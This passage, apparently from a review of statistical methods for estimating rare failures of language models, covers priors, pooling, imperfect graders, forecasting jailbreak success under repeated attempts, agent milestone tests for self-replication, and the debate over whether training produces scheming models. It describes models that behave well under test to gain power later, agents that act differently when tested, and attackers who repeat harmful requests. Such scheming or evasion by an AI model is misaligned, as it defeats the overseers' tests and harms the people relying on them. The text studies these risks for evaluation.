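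None of these reruns included a model that almost never fails, and good average coverage at ordinary accuracies doesn't guarantee good coverage for such a model. With 100 questions and no failures, the uniform prior's 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. A model that fails once in 10,000 questions will nearly always get this result, and its true failure rate of 0.01% lies below the interval. The error is cautious because it overstates the failure rate, and an evaluator can avoid it by reporting only an upper bound.

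Classical methods do not always avoid choosing a prior either. The Clopper-Pearson interval for accuracy, which guarantees at least its stated coverage, takes its lower limit from the posterior under a Beta(0, 1) prior and its upper limit from the posterior under a Beta(1, 0) prior. In effect, it adds one imaginary failure to the data for the lower limit and one imaginary success for the upper. Both priors are improper, and using them together makes the interval wider than a uniform prior would.

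### Sharing information across related tasks

Benchmark questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less evidence than ten about different passages. Bowyer and colleagues account for this with a hierarchical model. The language model's overall accuracy $\theta$ has a uniform prior. Its accuracy on each passage is drawn from Beta($d\theta$, $d(1-\theta)$), where $d$ controls how similar these accuracies are and has a Gamma(1, 1) prior. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this method produced intervals with the right coverage at every benchmark size. A classical correction for grouping, which Evan Miller recommended in a 2024 report for Anthropic, did not work on small benchmarks.

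The HiBayES framework (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea, which statisticians call partial pooling, to tasks within larger domains, such as Python and C++ within coding. The fewer results a task has, the more its estimate depends on results from related tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the priors in HiBayES as uniform and noninformative.

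A flat prior at one level does not make the priors flat at the others. In Bowyer and colleagues' model, if the overall accuracy is 50% and $d$ is 1, the prior for each passage is Beta(½, ½), which is the Jeffreys prior and peaks at 0 and 1. The prior for how much tasks differ also matters more than its obscure position suggests. Let $\mu$ be the average failure rate in a domain and $\nu$ the number of imaginary tests that the related tasks contribute. A task with $x$ failures in $n$ tests then has an estimated failure rate of

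$$\frac{x+\mu\nu}{n+\nu}.$$

Suppose the average failure rate is 1% and a new task fails two of its first four tests. If $\nu$ is 1, the estimate is 40%, but if $\nu$ is 50, it is under 5%. Pooling can therefore lead an assessor to mistake a dangerous weakness for bad luck. The four tests cannot show which value of $\nu$ is right. It has to be estimated from how much the other tasks differ, and two or three tasks are too few to estimate it well.

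### Running the same prompt many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2025 workshop paper, estimates a separate pass rate for each prompt. Each pass rate has an independent beta prior, which is updated after every run of that prompt. The results give a posterior for any summary of the pass rates, such as their average, the lowest of them, or the number above 90%.

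They compared these summaries with the result of a single run in which the model always chose its most probable next word. On 27 questions from GAIA, a test of web research, the single run passed 17, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six. This comparison is a little unfair because passing a question once doesn't imply a pass rate above 90%. The averages are more comparable, at 63% for the single run and 54% for the posterior. Chance or the different way of choosing words could explain this gap of two or three questions.

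The results for individual prompts are more useful to a safety analyst. There was a 90% probability that, for at least one of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, GPT-4o-mini refused less than 2% of the time. An attacker who sent that request would almost always get a harmful answer, even if the model's average refusal rate were high.

Such summaries can depend heavily on the prior. If a prompt passes all of its first three runs, the probability that its pass rate exceeds 90% is 34% under a uniform prior and 59% under the Jeffreys prior. Estimates for the worst prompt also depend on whether the priors are independent across prompts. If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests on all of 15 runs, the median estimate for its lowest refusal rate on any request is only 73% with independent uniform priors and about 79% with independent Jeffreys priors. These estimates are low because each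 prompt has a small chance of a poor refusal rate despite its perfect record, and among 100 prompts at least one probably has a poor rate. A prior that shared information across prompts would use the other prompts' perfect records and give a higher estimate. Kher and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

The method also chooses which prompt to run next. If $g$ is the probability that a prompt's pass rate is below the chosen threshold, the prompt contributes $g(1-g)$ to the variance of the number of prompts above the threshold. The algorithm picks the prompt whose next result should reduce this variance most, so it rarely reruns prompts that are clearly above or below the threshold. On GAIA and on ALFWorld, a simulated household-task benchmark, this needed 43–44% fewer runs than testing every prompt equally. It gave no real advantage on JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%, since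 most refusal rates were so high that the algorithm kept checking the same large group of prompts.

### A coin and a set of priors

An analyst who cannot choose between priors can use many of them and report the range of answers, an approach called imprecise probability. Conservative Bayesian inference also considers many priors but reports only the worst result.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues introduce sets of priors with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A single Beta(2, 2) prior gives a posterior mean of 5/14, or 0.36, for the probability of heads. They then let both parameters of the beta prior take any value from 1 to 3. The posterior mean now ranges from 4/14, or 0.29, under Beta(1, 3) to 6/14, or 0.43, under Beta(3, 1). (They print 0.31 to 0.38, which does not follow from their formula.) The range narrows with more tosses if the coin keeps landing heads 30% of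 the time.

| Tosses | Heads | Lowest posterior mean | Highest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.298 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.2998 | 0.3018 |

The narrowing is less reassuring when nothing fails. If heads stands for a failure and 1,000 tests produce none, the same set of priors gives failure rates from 1/1,004 to 3/1,004. The highest rate is three times the lowest, and, as with the standard priors, more clean tests would not change that ratio. The ratio makes little difference for the next task, which has a 99.7% to 99.9% chance of success, but a large difference over a long run. The chance that the next 1,000 tasks all succeed is anywhere from 13% to 50%.

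### From the coin to a language model

HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, combines a set of priors with partial pooling. Each domain has an average success rate $\mu$ with a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, and a pooling strength $\nu$ with a Gamma($c$, $d$) prior, whose mean is $c/d$. The assessor gives a range for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ instead of a single value.

Turning beliefs into such ranges is difficult because the ranges can include priors that contradict those beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, which they translate into $a$ from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4. But these ranges also allow $a=8$ with $b=4$, which implies an expected success rate of 67%, below the assessor's range.

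The operational profile determines how the model's success rates are weighted. If 70% of a customer's coding requests concern Python, the model's success rate on Python gets a weight of 0.7 in the coding average, and the domains are then weighted in the same way. A benchmark's size doesn't show how often people ask for that kind of help, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use dataset sizes as weights in most of their experiments because they lack real data. They suggest that records of how people use chatbots could provide better weights.

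They tested four models on two coding and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, but only 55% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from school exams. If RACE-H questions make up 10% of use, its average for reading is 87%, and if they make up 90%, it is 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change lowers its average only from 89% to 85%. No plausible disagreement about priors would move these figures as much as the change in profile moves GPT-4o's. (The much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on RACE-H, so a grading fault may explain part of GPT-4o's low score.)

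Their ranking of the four models is less reliable. They place GPT-4o second overall, close behind Sonnet 4.5, but applying their weights to their table of scores puts GPT-4o last, at about 68% compared with 80% or more for the others.

In simulations with a known true success rate of 58.6%, the choice of prior hardly mattered. With 1,900 test results across four tasks and the correct operational profile, the posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% across the set of priors. The 90% interval was about eight times as wide, from 54.5% to 61.0%. The range of medians can miss the true value, as it did here, because it measures only disagreement between priors and not sampling error. With ten times as many results, the range shrank to about a sixth of its width. However, two of the published ranges for the larger sample lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible for medians, so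 at least some of those figures must be wrong.

The priors for the average success rate, set by $a$ and $b$, mainly moved the estimates up or down. The priors for pooling, set by $c$ and $d$, mainly changed the width of the range, and $d$ had the largest effect. This makes sense because each domain had only two tasks, which give little information about how much tasks in that domain usually differ. The published ranges may be too narrow because they come from 160 sampled combinations of the four parameters, and a sample can easily miss the most extreme combinations.

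The range for the chance of completing a run without failure also depended on the number of future tasks. It was narrow for one task, widest for about six, and then narrowed again as every model's chance approached zero. If the success rate is $p$, a small disagreement about it has the largest effect on $p^n$ when $n$ is near $-1/\ln p$. The run length at which the choice of prior matters most therefore increases with the model's reliability, from about six tasks at a success rate of 85% to about 1,000 at 99.9%.

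All of this assumes that each task starts in a new conversation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to check the effect of memory by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous conversation and then raising the assumed success rate from 91.5% to 94% or 94.5%. The estimates rose smoothly, and the researchers concluded that their results were stable. But linked results also provide less information than independent ones, as the work on protection software showed, and changing the success rate does not test for that.

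### A set that never learns

The coin's set of priors assumes a good deal, since it rules out an expected probability of heads below 0.25 before the first toss. An analyst who knows nothing about the coin might want to include every beta prior. The posterior mean, $(\alpha+3)/(\alpha+\beta+10)$, can then take any value between 0 and 1, because a large enough $\alpha$ or $\beta$ outweighs the ten tosses. However many tosses there are, a set wide enough to express complete ignorance contains priors that outweigh them, so the range of posterior means never narrows and the analyst learns nothing.

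A common compromise is to include every beta prior whose parameters add up to a fixed number, such as 2, which limits how much any prior can outweigh the data. Each prior is then equivalent to two imaginary tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. Statisticians call this near-ignorance because the expected probability of heads can still be anything between 0 and 1 before the first toss. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the posterior mean lies between $k/(n+2)$ and $(k+2)/(n+2)$. Three heads in ten tosses give a range of 0.25 to 0.42, and 1,000 tests without a failure give a mean failure rate between 0 and 0.2%.

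This works only if the analyst can see whether each result is a failure. Piatti, Zaffalon, Trojani and Hutter showed in 2009 that learning can fail again when the analyst sees only an imperfect indicator of the property of interest. If the indicator can give any reading whatever the property's true value, a near-ignorant set of priors still gives an uninformative range, from 0 to 1, after any amount of data.

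### When another model does the grading

This result matters for language models because evaluators often use a second model to grade the answers. Suppose the grader flags 90% of bad answers and 1% of good ones, and the evaluator knows both figures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader flags a share $0.01+0.89p$ of all answers on average. Suppose it flags 20 of 1,000 answers. The table gives the estimated failure rate for several priors in the near-ignorant set, first assuming a perfect grader and then accounting for its errors.

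| Prior mean of the failure rate | Estimate with a perfect grader | Estimate with the imperfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 50% (uniform) | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.56% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.11% |
| One in a million | 2.0% | 0.0001% |

If the grader is perfect, a single flag proves that the failure rate is not zero, and all the priors soon lead to similar estimates. With the imperfect grader, all 20 flags could be false alarms. The evaluator would expect about ten false alarms from a model that never fails, and the data are only about 50 times as likely under a failure rate of 1.1% as under a rate of zero. A prior concentrated strongly enough near zero can outweigh that evidence. More answers would strengthen the evidence, but the set always contains a prior concentrated even more strongly near zero that would still outweigh it.

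The failure is much more serious at the low end than at the high end. These data would give an estimate near 100% only if the prior mean were a decimal point followed by more than 900 nines. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound loses almost nothing by excluding such priors. But the lower bound depends on the smallest prior mean she allows, and lowering that mean from 1% to 0.1% reduces the estimate by a factor of five. This matters if she wants to show that a model has a fault at all, or that a new version has removed it.

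An evaluator rarely knows the grader's error rates exactly, and even with a single ordinary prior, grading more answers cannot resolve the resulting uncertainty about the model's failure rate. Kher and colleagues note that when a grader is inconsistent, their estimated pass rates reflect both the model and the grader. Suppose a grader that never gives false alarms flags none of 1,000 answers. With a uniform prior, that same result implies a failure rate of about 0.1% if the grader catches every bad answer, 0.2% if it catches half, and 1% if it catches one in ten.

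Evaluators have to check the grader to tell these cases apart. If the true failure rate is 1% and the grader misses nine failures out of ten, a person who correctly judges 300 random unflagged answers has a 93% chance of finding at least one bad one. If failures were a hundred times rarer, the person would need to judge about 30,000 answers to have the same chance. Evaluators can instead give the grader answers they know are bad, which takes much less work. But the measured error rate then applies only to the kinds of failure they thought of, and a grader trained on similar data to the tested model may fail to recognize that model's mistakes.

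## Rare harmful outputs: forecasting from a clean test record

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts a typical evaluation of a language model at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Harmful answers that never appeared in testing can therefore appear in use, even if the grader made no mistakes. The chance of this depends on failure rates too low for the tests to detect, so the forecast depends mostly on the prior's shape near a failure rate of zero.

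### Ten thousand tests and a million uses

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests drawn from its operational profile, and people then use it a million times. Under a beta prior with small parameters, the chance of no failure in $m$ uses after $n$ clean tests is approximately

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+m}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The fraction in brackets is 1/101. The uniform prior has $\alpha=1$, so the chance of no failure is about 1% and the chance of at least one is 99%. The Jeffreys prior has $\alpha=1/2$, which gives a 90% chance of at least one failure. That chance would be 37% with $\alpha=0.1$ and under 5% with $\alpha=0.01$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a steeper peak near zero, and the test results cannot determine how steep it should be, just as they could not determine the cut-off of a log-uniform prior.

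| Prior | Chance of at least one failure in a million uses |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform, cut off at $10^{-5}$ | over 99.99% |
| Uniform | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 90% |
| Log-uniform, cut off at $10^{-8}$ | 53% |
| Constrained noninformative, mean one in a million | 42% |
| Half at zero, half log-uniform cut off at $10^{-8}$ | 17% |
| Half at zero, half Jeffreys | 0.5% |
| Half at zero, half uniform | 0.01% |

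The priors in the last three rows give a 50% probability that the model never fails. In the last row, the clean record raises that probability to 99.99%, by the same calculation as for perfect protection software. The expected number of failures in a million uses is then 0.01, compared with about 100 under the plain uniform prior.

The 0.01% figure comes almost entirely from the uniform half of the prior, which is as optimistic here as it was for protection software. The 50% belief in a perfect model does not explain it, since the 17% row contains the same belief. An assessor who commits only to that 50% can use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to find the worst case, which puts the other half of her probability at a failure rate of about five in a million. At that rate, a model would probably pass 10,000 tests but would almost certainly fail at least once in a million uses. Her chance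 of at least one failure is therefore 48%.

### Estimating the shape from prompts that differ

An analyst can sometimes measure the distribution's shape near zero instead of assuming it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who repeat a harmful request until the model complies. Each request has its own chance of getting a harmful answer on one attempt, and the paper assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution across requests. This distribution describes differences between requests, which testers can observe, whereas the beta distribution in the million-use forecast described ignorance about a single rate.

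A request with chance $p$ gets no harmful answer in $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that still have not worked. For large $N$, the share that has worked at least once is therefore approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unsuccessful requests by $10^{-\alpha}$. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows quickly when $\alpha$ is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

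Two of their attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini show that success on the first attempt poorly predicts success over many attempts. The fitted distributions imply that the first method works on 27% of initial attempts and the second on 15%. But $\alpha$ is 0.16 for the first and 0.37 for the second, so each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 69% of the remaining requests unsuccessful with the first method and 43% with the second. By about 15 attempts, the second method has the higher success rate. After 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates are 75% for the first method and 93% for the second.

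Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts by running each of 159 requests 10,000 times for every combination of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. They used only 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000. Their preferred estimate multiplies the measured share of requests still unsuccessful after 100 attempts by $(100/1{,}000)^{\alpha}$, which has the same form as the million-use forecast. The average error was 1.7 percentage points.

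A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.0 points and never overestimated. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, the same unsafe conclusion that the Haldane prior leads to in the limit.

The low average error makes the forecasts look slightly better than they are, since eight of the twelve measured rates were above 92% and left little room for a large miss. The worst forecast was 82.5% against a measured 88.6%, and most of the other errors were also underestimates. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, one of them borderline, too many requests almost always or almost never worked. The fitted values apply only to the chosen requests, attack and judge. The forecasts extended to only ten times the test budget, compared with a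 hundred times in the million-use example.

The method only works if some requests have produced harmful answers. If none had, the best fit would be a rate of zero for every request, and the forecast would be no risk. A developer with a clean record would still have to choose $\alpha$ herself.

The chance of a harmful output also depends on whether attackers repeat one request or keep changing it. With the first method's fitted values, an attacker who tries one random request ten times has a 49% chance of at least one success, while an attacker who tries ten different requests once each has a 96% chance. Changing requests helps because an attacker whose first request rarely works may find one that works more often.

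### Requests that can never work

Under a beta distribution every request has some chance of working, so the formula's risk approaches 1 as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues also derive a version with a point mass at zero. If a share $\pi$ of requests can never produce a harmful answer, the risk becomes

$$(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right),$$

which levels off at $1-\pi$, the share of requests that can fail. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, no number of attempts would bring the risk above 80%.

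The published comparisons use only the version without the point mass, and it would be hard to tell from attempts alone which version is right for the hardest requests. With the values fitted to the first attack method, about 9% of requests work less than once in a million attempts. Even 10,000 attempts at each would rarely distinguish these requests from impossible ones. If they were impossible, the long-run risk would be 91% instead of 100%.

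Whether the point mass is realistic depends on the safeguards around the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that a safety filter or a hard refusal could make harmful answers to some requests impossible. A model without such safeguards chooses each word at random from a range of possibilities, so its probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A 50% prior for "never fails" is therefore harder to defend for a language model without safeguards than for simple protection software.

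### Getting more than a pass from each test

A passed test gives more information if the tester also knows how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues calculate the probability that each query produces a specified harmful output, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words. Even if no test query produced a harmful answer, the largest of these probabilities suggest how likely the worst query in a bigger sample might be to produce one.

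Jones and colleagues transform each probability $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$ and plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line through those points and extend it to the rarer queries expected in deployment. The straight line takes the place of a prior. Extreme value theory shows that the largest values from many distributions approach one of three shapes, and they assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line on this plot. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

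They compared the Gumbel method with fitting a log-normal distribution to the negative logarithms of all the test probabilities. Both methods forecast how often queries would exceed a danger threshold that almost none of the test queries had reached. The Gumbel forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. So two reasonable curves fitted to the same test data can give forecasts for rare queries that differ even more than those from the standard priors.

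The Gumbel method also makes large errors on individual forecasts. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query's probability of producing a specific harmful text, they came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They could check forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Still, their assumption is easier to check than a prior for a clean record, because a developer can test the line on a larger sample of queries before release.

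### Bounds that need no prior

A Clopper-Pearson bound avoids both a prior and an assumed curve. After $n$ tests without a failure, the interval for the failure rate runs from zero to

$$1-\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. For 10,000 clean tests and 95% confidence, the upper limit is 0.00037. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that all have the same chance of failure. As in RAND's calculation for self-driving cars, the 95% is not a probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit.

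The interval is almost useless for forecasting a million uses. The expected number of failures ranges from zero at its lower limit to about 370 at its upper limit, so the chance of at least one failure could be anything from 0 to practically 100%. The developer would need about 370 million clean tests to bring the top of that range down to 1%. The priors gave definite forecasts from 10,000 tests only because they added information that the tests did not provide.

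Nazeri and colleagues note two weaknesses of Clopper-Pearson for language models. The lower limit stays at zero until a test fails, and both limits hold only at the chosen confidence level. They propose a lower bound that holds with certainty. It applies to one fixed prompt and requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word).

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A search program explores the tree, and a classifier checks each partial answer. When the classifier finds one harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, even if the program has covered little of the tree. The program uses patterns in the model's internal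 activity to choose branches likely to lead to harmful answers. If those patterns are a poor guide, the bound is lower but still correct.

In one experiment on a small Llama model, a search that generated 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about four in ten million on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt. If people sent that exact prompt a million times, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be at least 35%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%, which is wide partly because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 70 complete answers. But a tester would need millions of answers to observe a rate of four in ten million by sampling.

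The certainty depends entirely on the classifier, which takes the place of a prior here. In three of the four experiments, the classifier was a list of three terms, so an answer that mentioned one of them in a warning would count as harmful. The method also assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever follows. Because it gives only a lower bound for one prompt, it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

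### Choosing which inputs count

All of these methods still need an operational profile. OpenAI estimates one by taking recent conversations with an older model and regenerating the replies with the model it plans to release. According to AlgeriaTech, the method's estimates of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but the method could not reliably find behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still have a 99% chance of appearing at least once in a million messages.

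Other researchers make rare failures easier to observe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten causes an unusually long answer, and small changes to those prompts cause an extremely long answer one time in ten, the extreme answers have a probability of about 1%. Adding steps lets the method estimate the probability of much rarer events, and it needed as few as 200 evaluations.

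Eshra and colleagues create their prompts by using a second model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens. The resulting distribution of prompts is precisely defined but does not resemble what people type. The estimated probabilities changed substantially when they used a different second model. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

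### Clean records for agents that act in many steps

An agent may need to complete several steps before it can do serious harm, such as acquiring servers and then installing itself on them. Testers often divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state for each one. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time depends on how much progress it would lose after a failure in real use.

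Suppose the agent must pass $k$ milestones and makes $B$ attempts, each at one milestone and each with the same small chance $p$ of success. If a failure sends it back to the start, it needs $k$ successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about $Bp^k$. If it keeps its milestones after a failure, it needs $k$ successes in total, and its chance of finishing is about $(Bp)^k/k!$.

They apply this to a record that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two Gemini models had each failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If $p$ were above 8.8%, forty straight failures would have had a probability below 2.5%, so rates up to 8.8% remain plausible at 97.5% confidence. Assuming equal chances at all four milestones is almost exactly the worst case. The chance of finishing stays at or below 1% for up to 185 attempts if the agent starts over after each failure, but for only 10 if it keeps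 its progress. With 169 attempts and $p$ at 8.8%, an agent that keeps its progress would finish more than 99.9% of the time.

The difference between an agent that starts over each time and one that keeps its progress grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has at most one chance in 10,000 of finishing four milestones within a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed tries if the agent starts over each time, and 16 million if it keeps its progress. Software agents that save files and notes are probably closer to the second case.

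Phuong and colleagues used independent uniform priors for the four milestones, which gave an upper bound of one in 2,700 for a single run through the whole task. The prior-free method gives about one in 16,600 at the same nominal level of 97.5%. That level means something different under each method, as it does for a single failure rate, but a bound without a prior is evidently not always more cautious.

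Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use strong assumptions about the agent instead of a prior. They assume that it cannot skip a milestone or find another route, and that its chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds its chance in the tests, whatever has happened earlier. The last assumption could fail if several attempts share a cause. Suppose that on 1% of days the agent has access to a tool that lets it pass every milestone, and that it otherwise always fails. Tests of separate milestones on different days would show a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives one chance in 10,000 of passing two in a row, but the true chance is 1% if both attempts fall on the same day.

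The bound of one in 16,600 for a single run is so low mainly because of the assumption about history. Bishop and Povyakalo published a bound in 2020 that allows any dependence between the parts of a system, and for the same forty failed tries it gives only about 9%. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks, which is some evidence against the assumption. The forty failures cannot test it, because every try began from a state that the testers had prepared. The assumption would also fail for an agent that behaves differently when it is being tested.

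## Hidden goals: putting a probability on a property that tests may miss

Researchers call it scheming when a model behaves well in training or testing in order to gain power later for goals of its own. An analyst who wants to include scheming in a PRA needs a probability that her model is a schemer. She can't get it by counting test failures, because a competent schemer would pass her tests. There is also no agreed list of the goals a model might have. Published estimates range from 0.1% or less to 25%, and much of the dispute is about whether it makes sense to count possible goals.

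### Counting goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out the best-known argument for expecting schemers. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in a game. To score well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins or getting the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the game, such as making as many paperclips as possible over all time, because such a goal gives it a reason to collect coins now and wait until it has more power. Many more schemer goals than non-schemer goals are therefore compatible with a high score. If training were equally likely to produce each compatible goal, the model would almost certainly be a schemer.

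Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because training may favour one class of goals over the other. He compares it to guessing where Bob went to eat. In a later version of the example, the town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. Carlsmith thinks that if we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should move some way towards 33% without ignoring the number of restaurants.

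He puts more weight on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a high-scoring schemer, so scheming should be given substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

His 25% is a judgment, not a calculation. Schemer goals seem worryingly common to him, but he also finds "this model scores well because it wants power later" a very specific story about any real model. The figure applies only to models that already pursue goals and understand that they are in training. An analyst who thinks there is a 40% chance her model meets both conditions would start from 10%.

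Carlsmith also explains how training could offset the greater number of schemer goals. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each of 100 training steps halves the schemers' advantage, the odds end up even. With 93 halvings, the probability of a schemer is still 99%, but with 107 it is below 1%. The strength of selection against schemers therefore matters at least as much as the number of schemer goals, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Rewarding good performance does not by itself select against schemers, since the schemers in this argument perform well.

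Schemers may be at a disadvantage because they have to do extra reasoning. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that deciding to play along takes ten of the 10,000 steps that a large model can perform in sequence, or 0.1% of its computation. The schemer can have a simpler goal, but that saves at most about a millionth of the model's parameters. He guesses that the extra computation outweighs this saving. He may be right, but the calculation compares a share of computation with a share of parameters, and nobody knows how much each matters in training relative to the other.

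### The same count applied to memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network that works on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on the rest. There are many more functions of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new examples.

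They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. About $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions give the right answer to all 992. If these functions were all equally likely, the chance of getting one that was right on more than half of the other sums would be about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. The network still learned to add numbers it had not seen.

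Training can also find bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network that was right on 98.5% of new examples. Ordinary training evidently avoids many bad solutions nearby.

Belrose and Pope think this refutes the hazy argument too, since there are also "lots of ways" to memorise. Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn would have been right to take memorising seriously. He returned to Bob, who played golf last week although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. We can infer that Bob likes golf, but hardly anything about where he eats. Similarly, networks' ability to generalise is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents memorising also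 works against schemers. A preference for simple functions would explain why networks generalise, but some schemers may have simple goals.

Carlsmith's reply seems right but limited. The addition example shows that a raw count of functions is useless for predicting what training will produce, but it does not show whether training favours or disfavours schemers.

Other researchers defend a different way of counting. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger starts with a computer program made of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A goal that takes ten more bits to specify than another is then about a thousandth as likely. Simple functions get most of the probability, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. One of the essay's authors saw no reason for a result about idealised computers to carry over to neural networks.

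When goals have different weights, the number of unwanted goals does not by itself determine the probability that a model has one. A later reviewer of the essay gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Defenders of counting agreed that a count needs weights, but maintained that any reasonable weights put most of the probability on goals that people would not want.

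The reviewer also pointed to an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a model to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The model learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the training. This is encouraging evidence about how goals generalise, but weaker evidence about scheming, because such a simple model could not have schemed.

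### Chords of a circle

Belrose and Pope also object to the principle of indifference itself, because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In May 2026, a debate on the forum LessWrong illustrated this with a problem named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on that circle.

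One method is to pick two random points on the circle and join them with a chord. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

Another method is to pick a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

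A third method is to pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. Now the point has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius. This has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats a different quantity as equally likely to take any value in its range. Let $x$ be the chord's distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius, so that the chord is longer than a side when $x$ is below 1/2. The method that gives 1/2 treats $x$ this way, the one that gives 1/4 uses $x^2$, and the one that gives 1/3 uses the angle between the endpoints. Choosing among them poses the same difficulty as choosing whether to be indifferent about a failure rate or its logarithm. A physical procedure for producing the chord would determine the probability. Spinning a pointer twice to mark two points on the rim gives 1/3, while scattering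 long straws over a floor and keeping those that cross a small circle gives 1/2.

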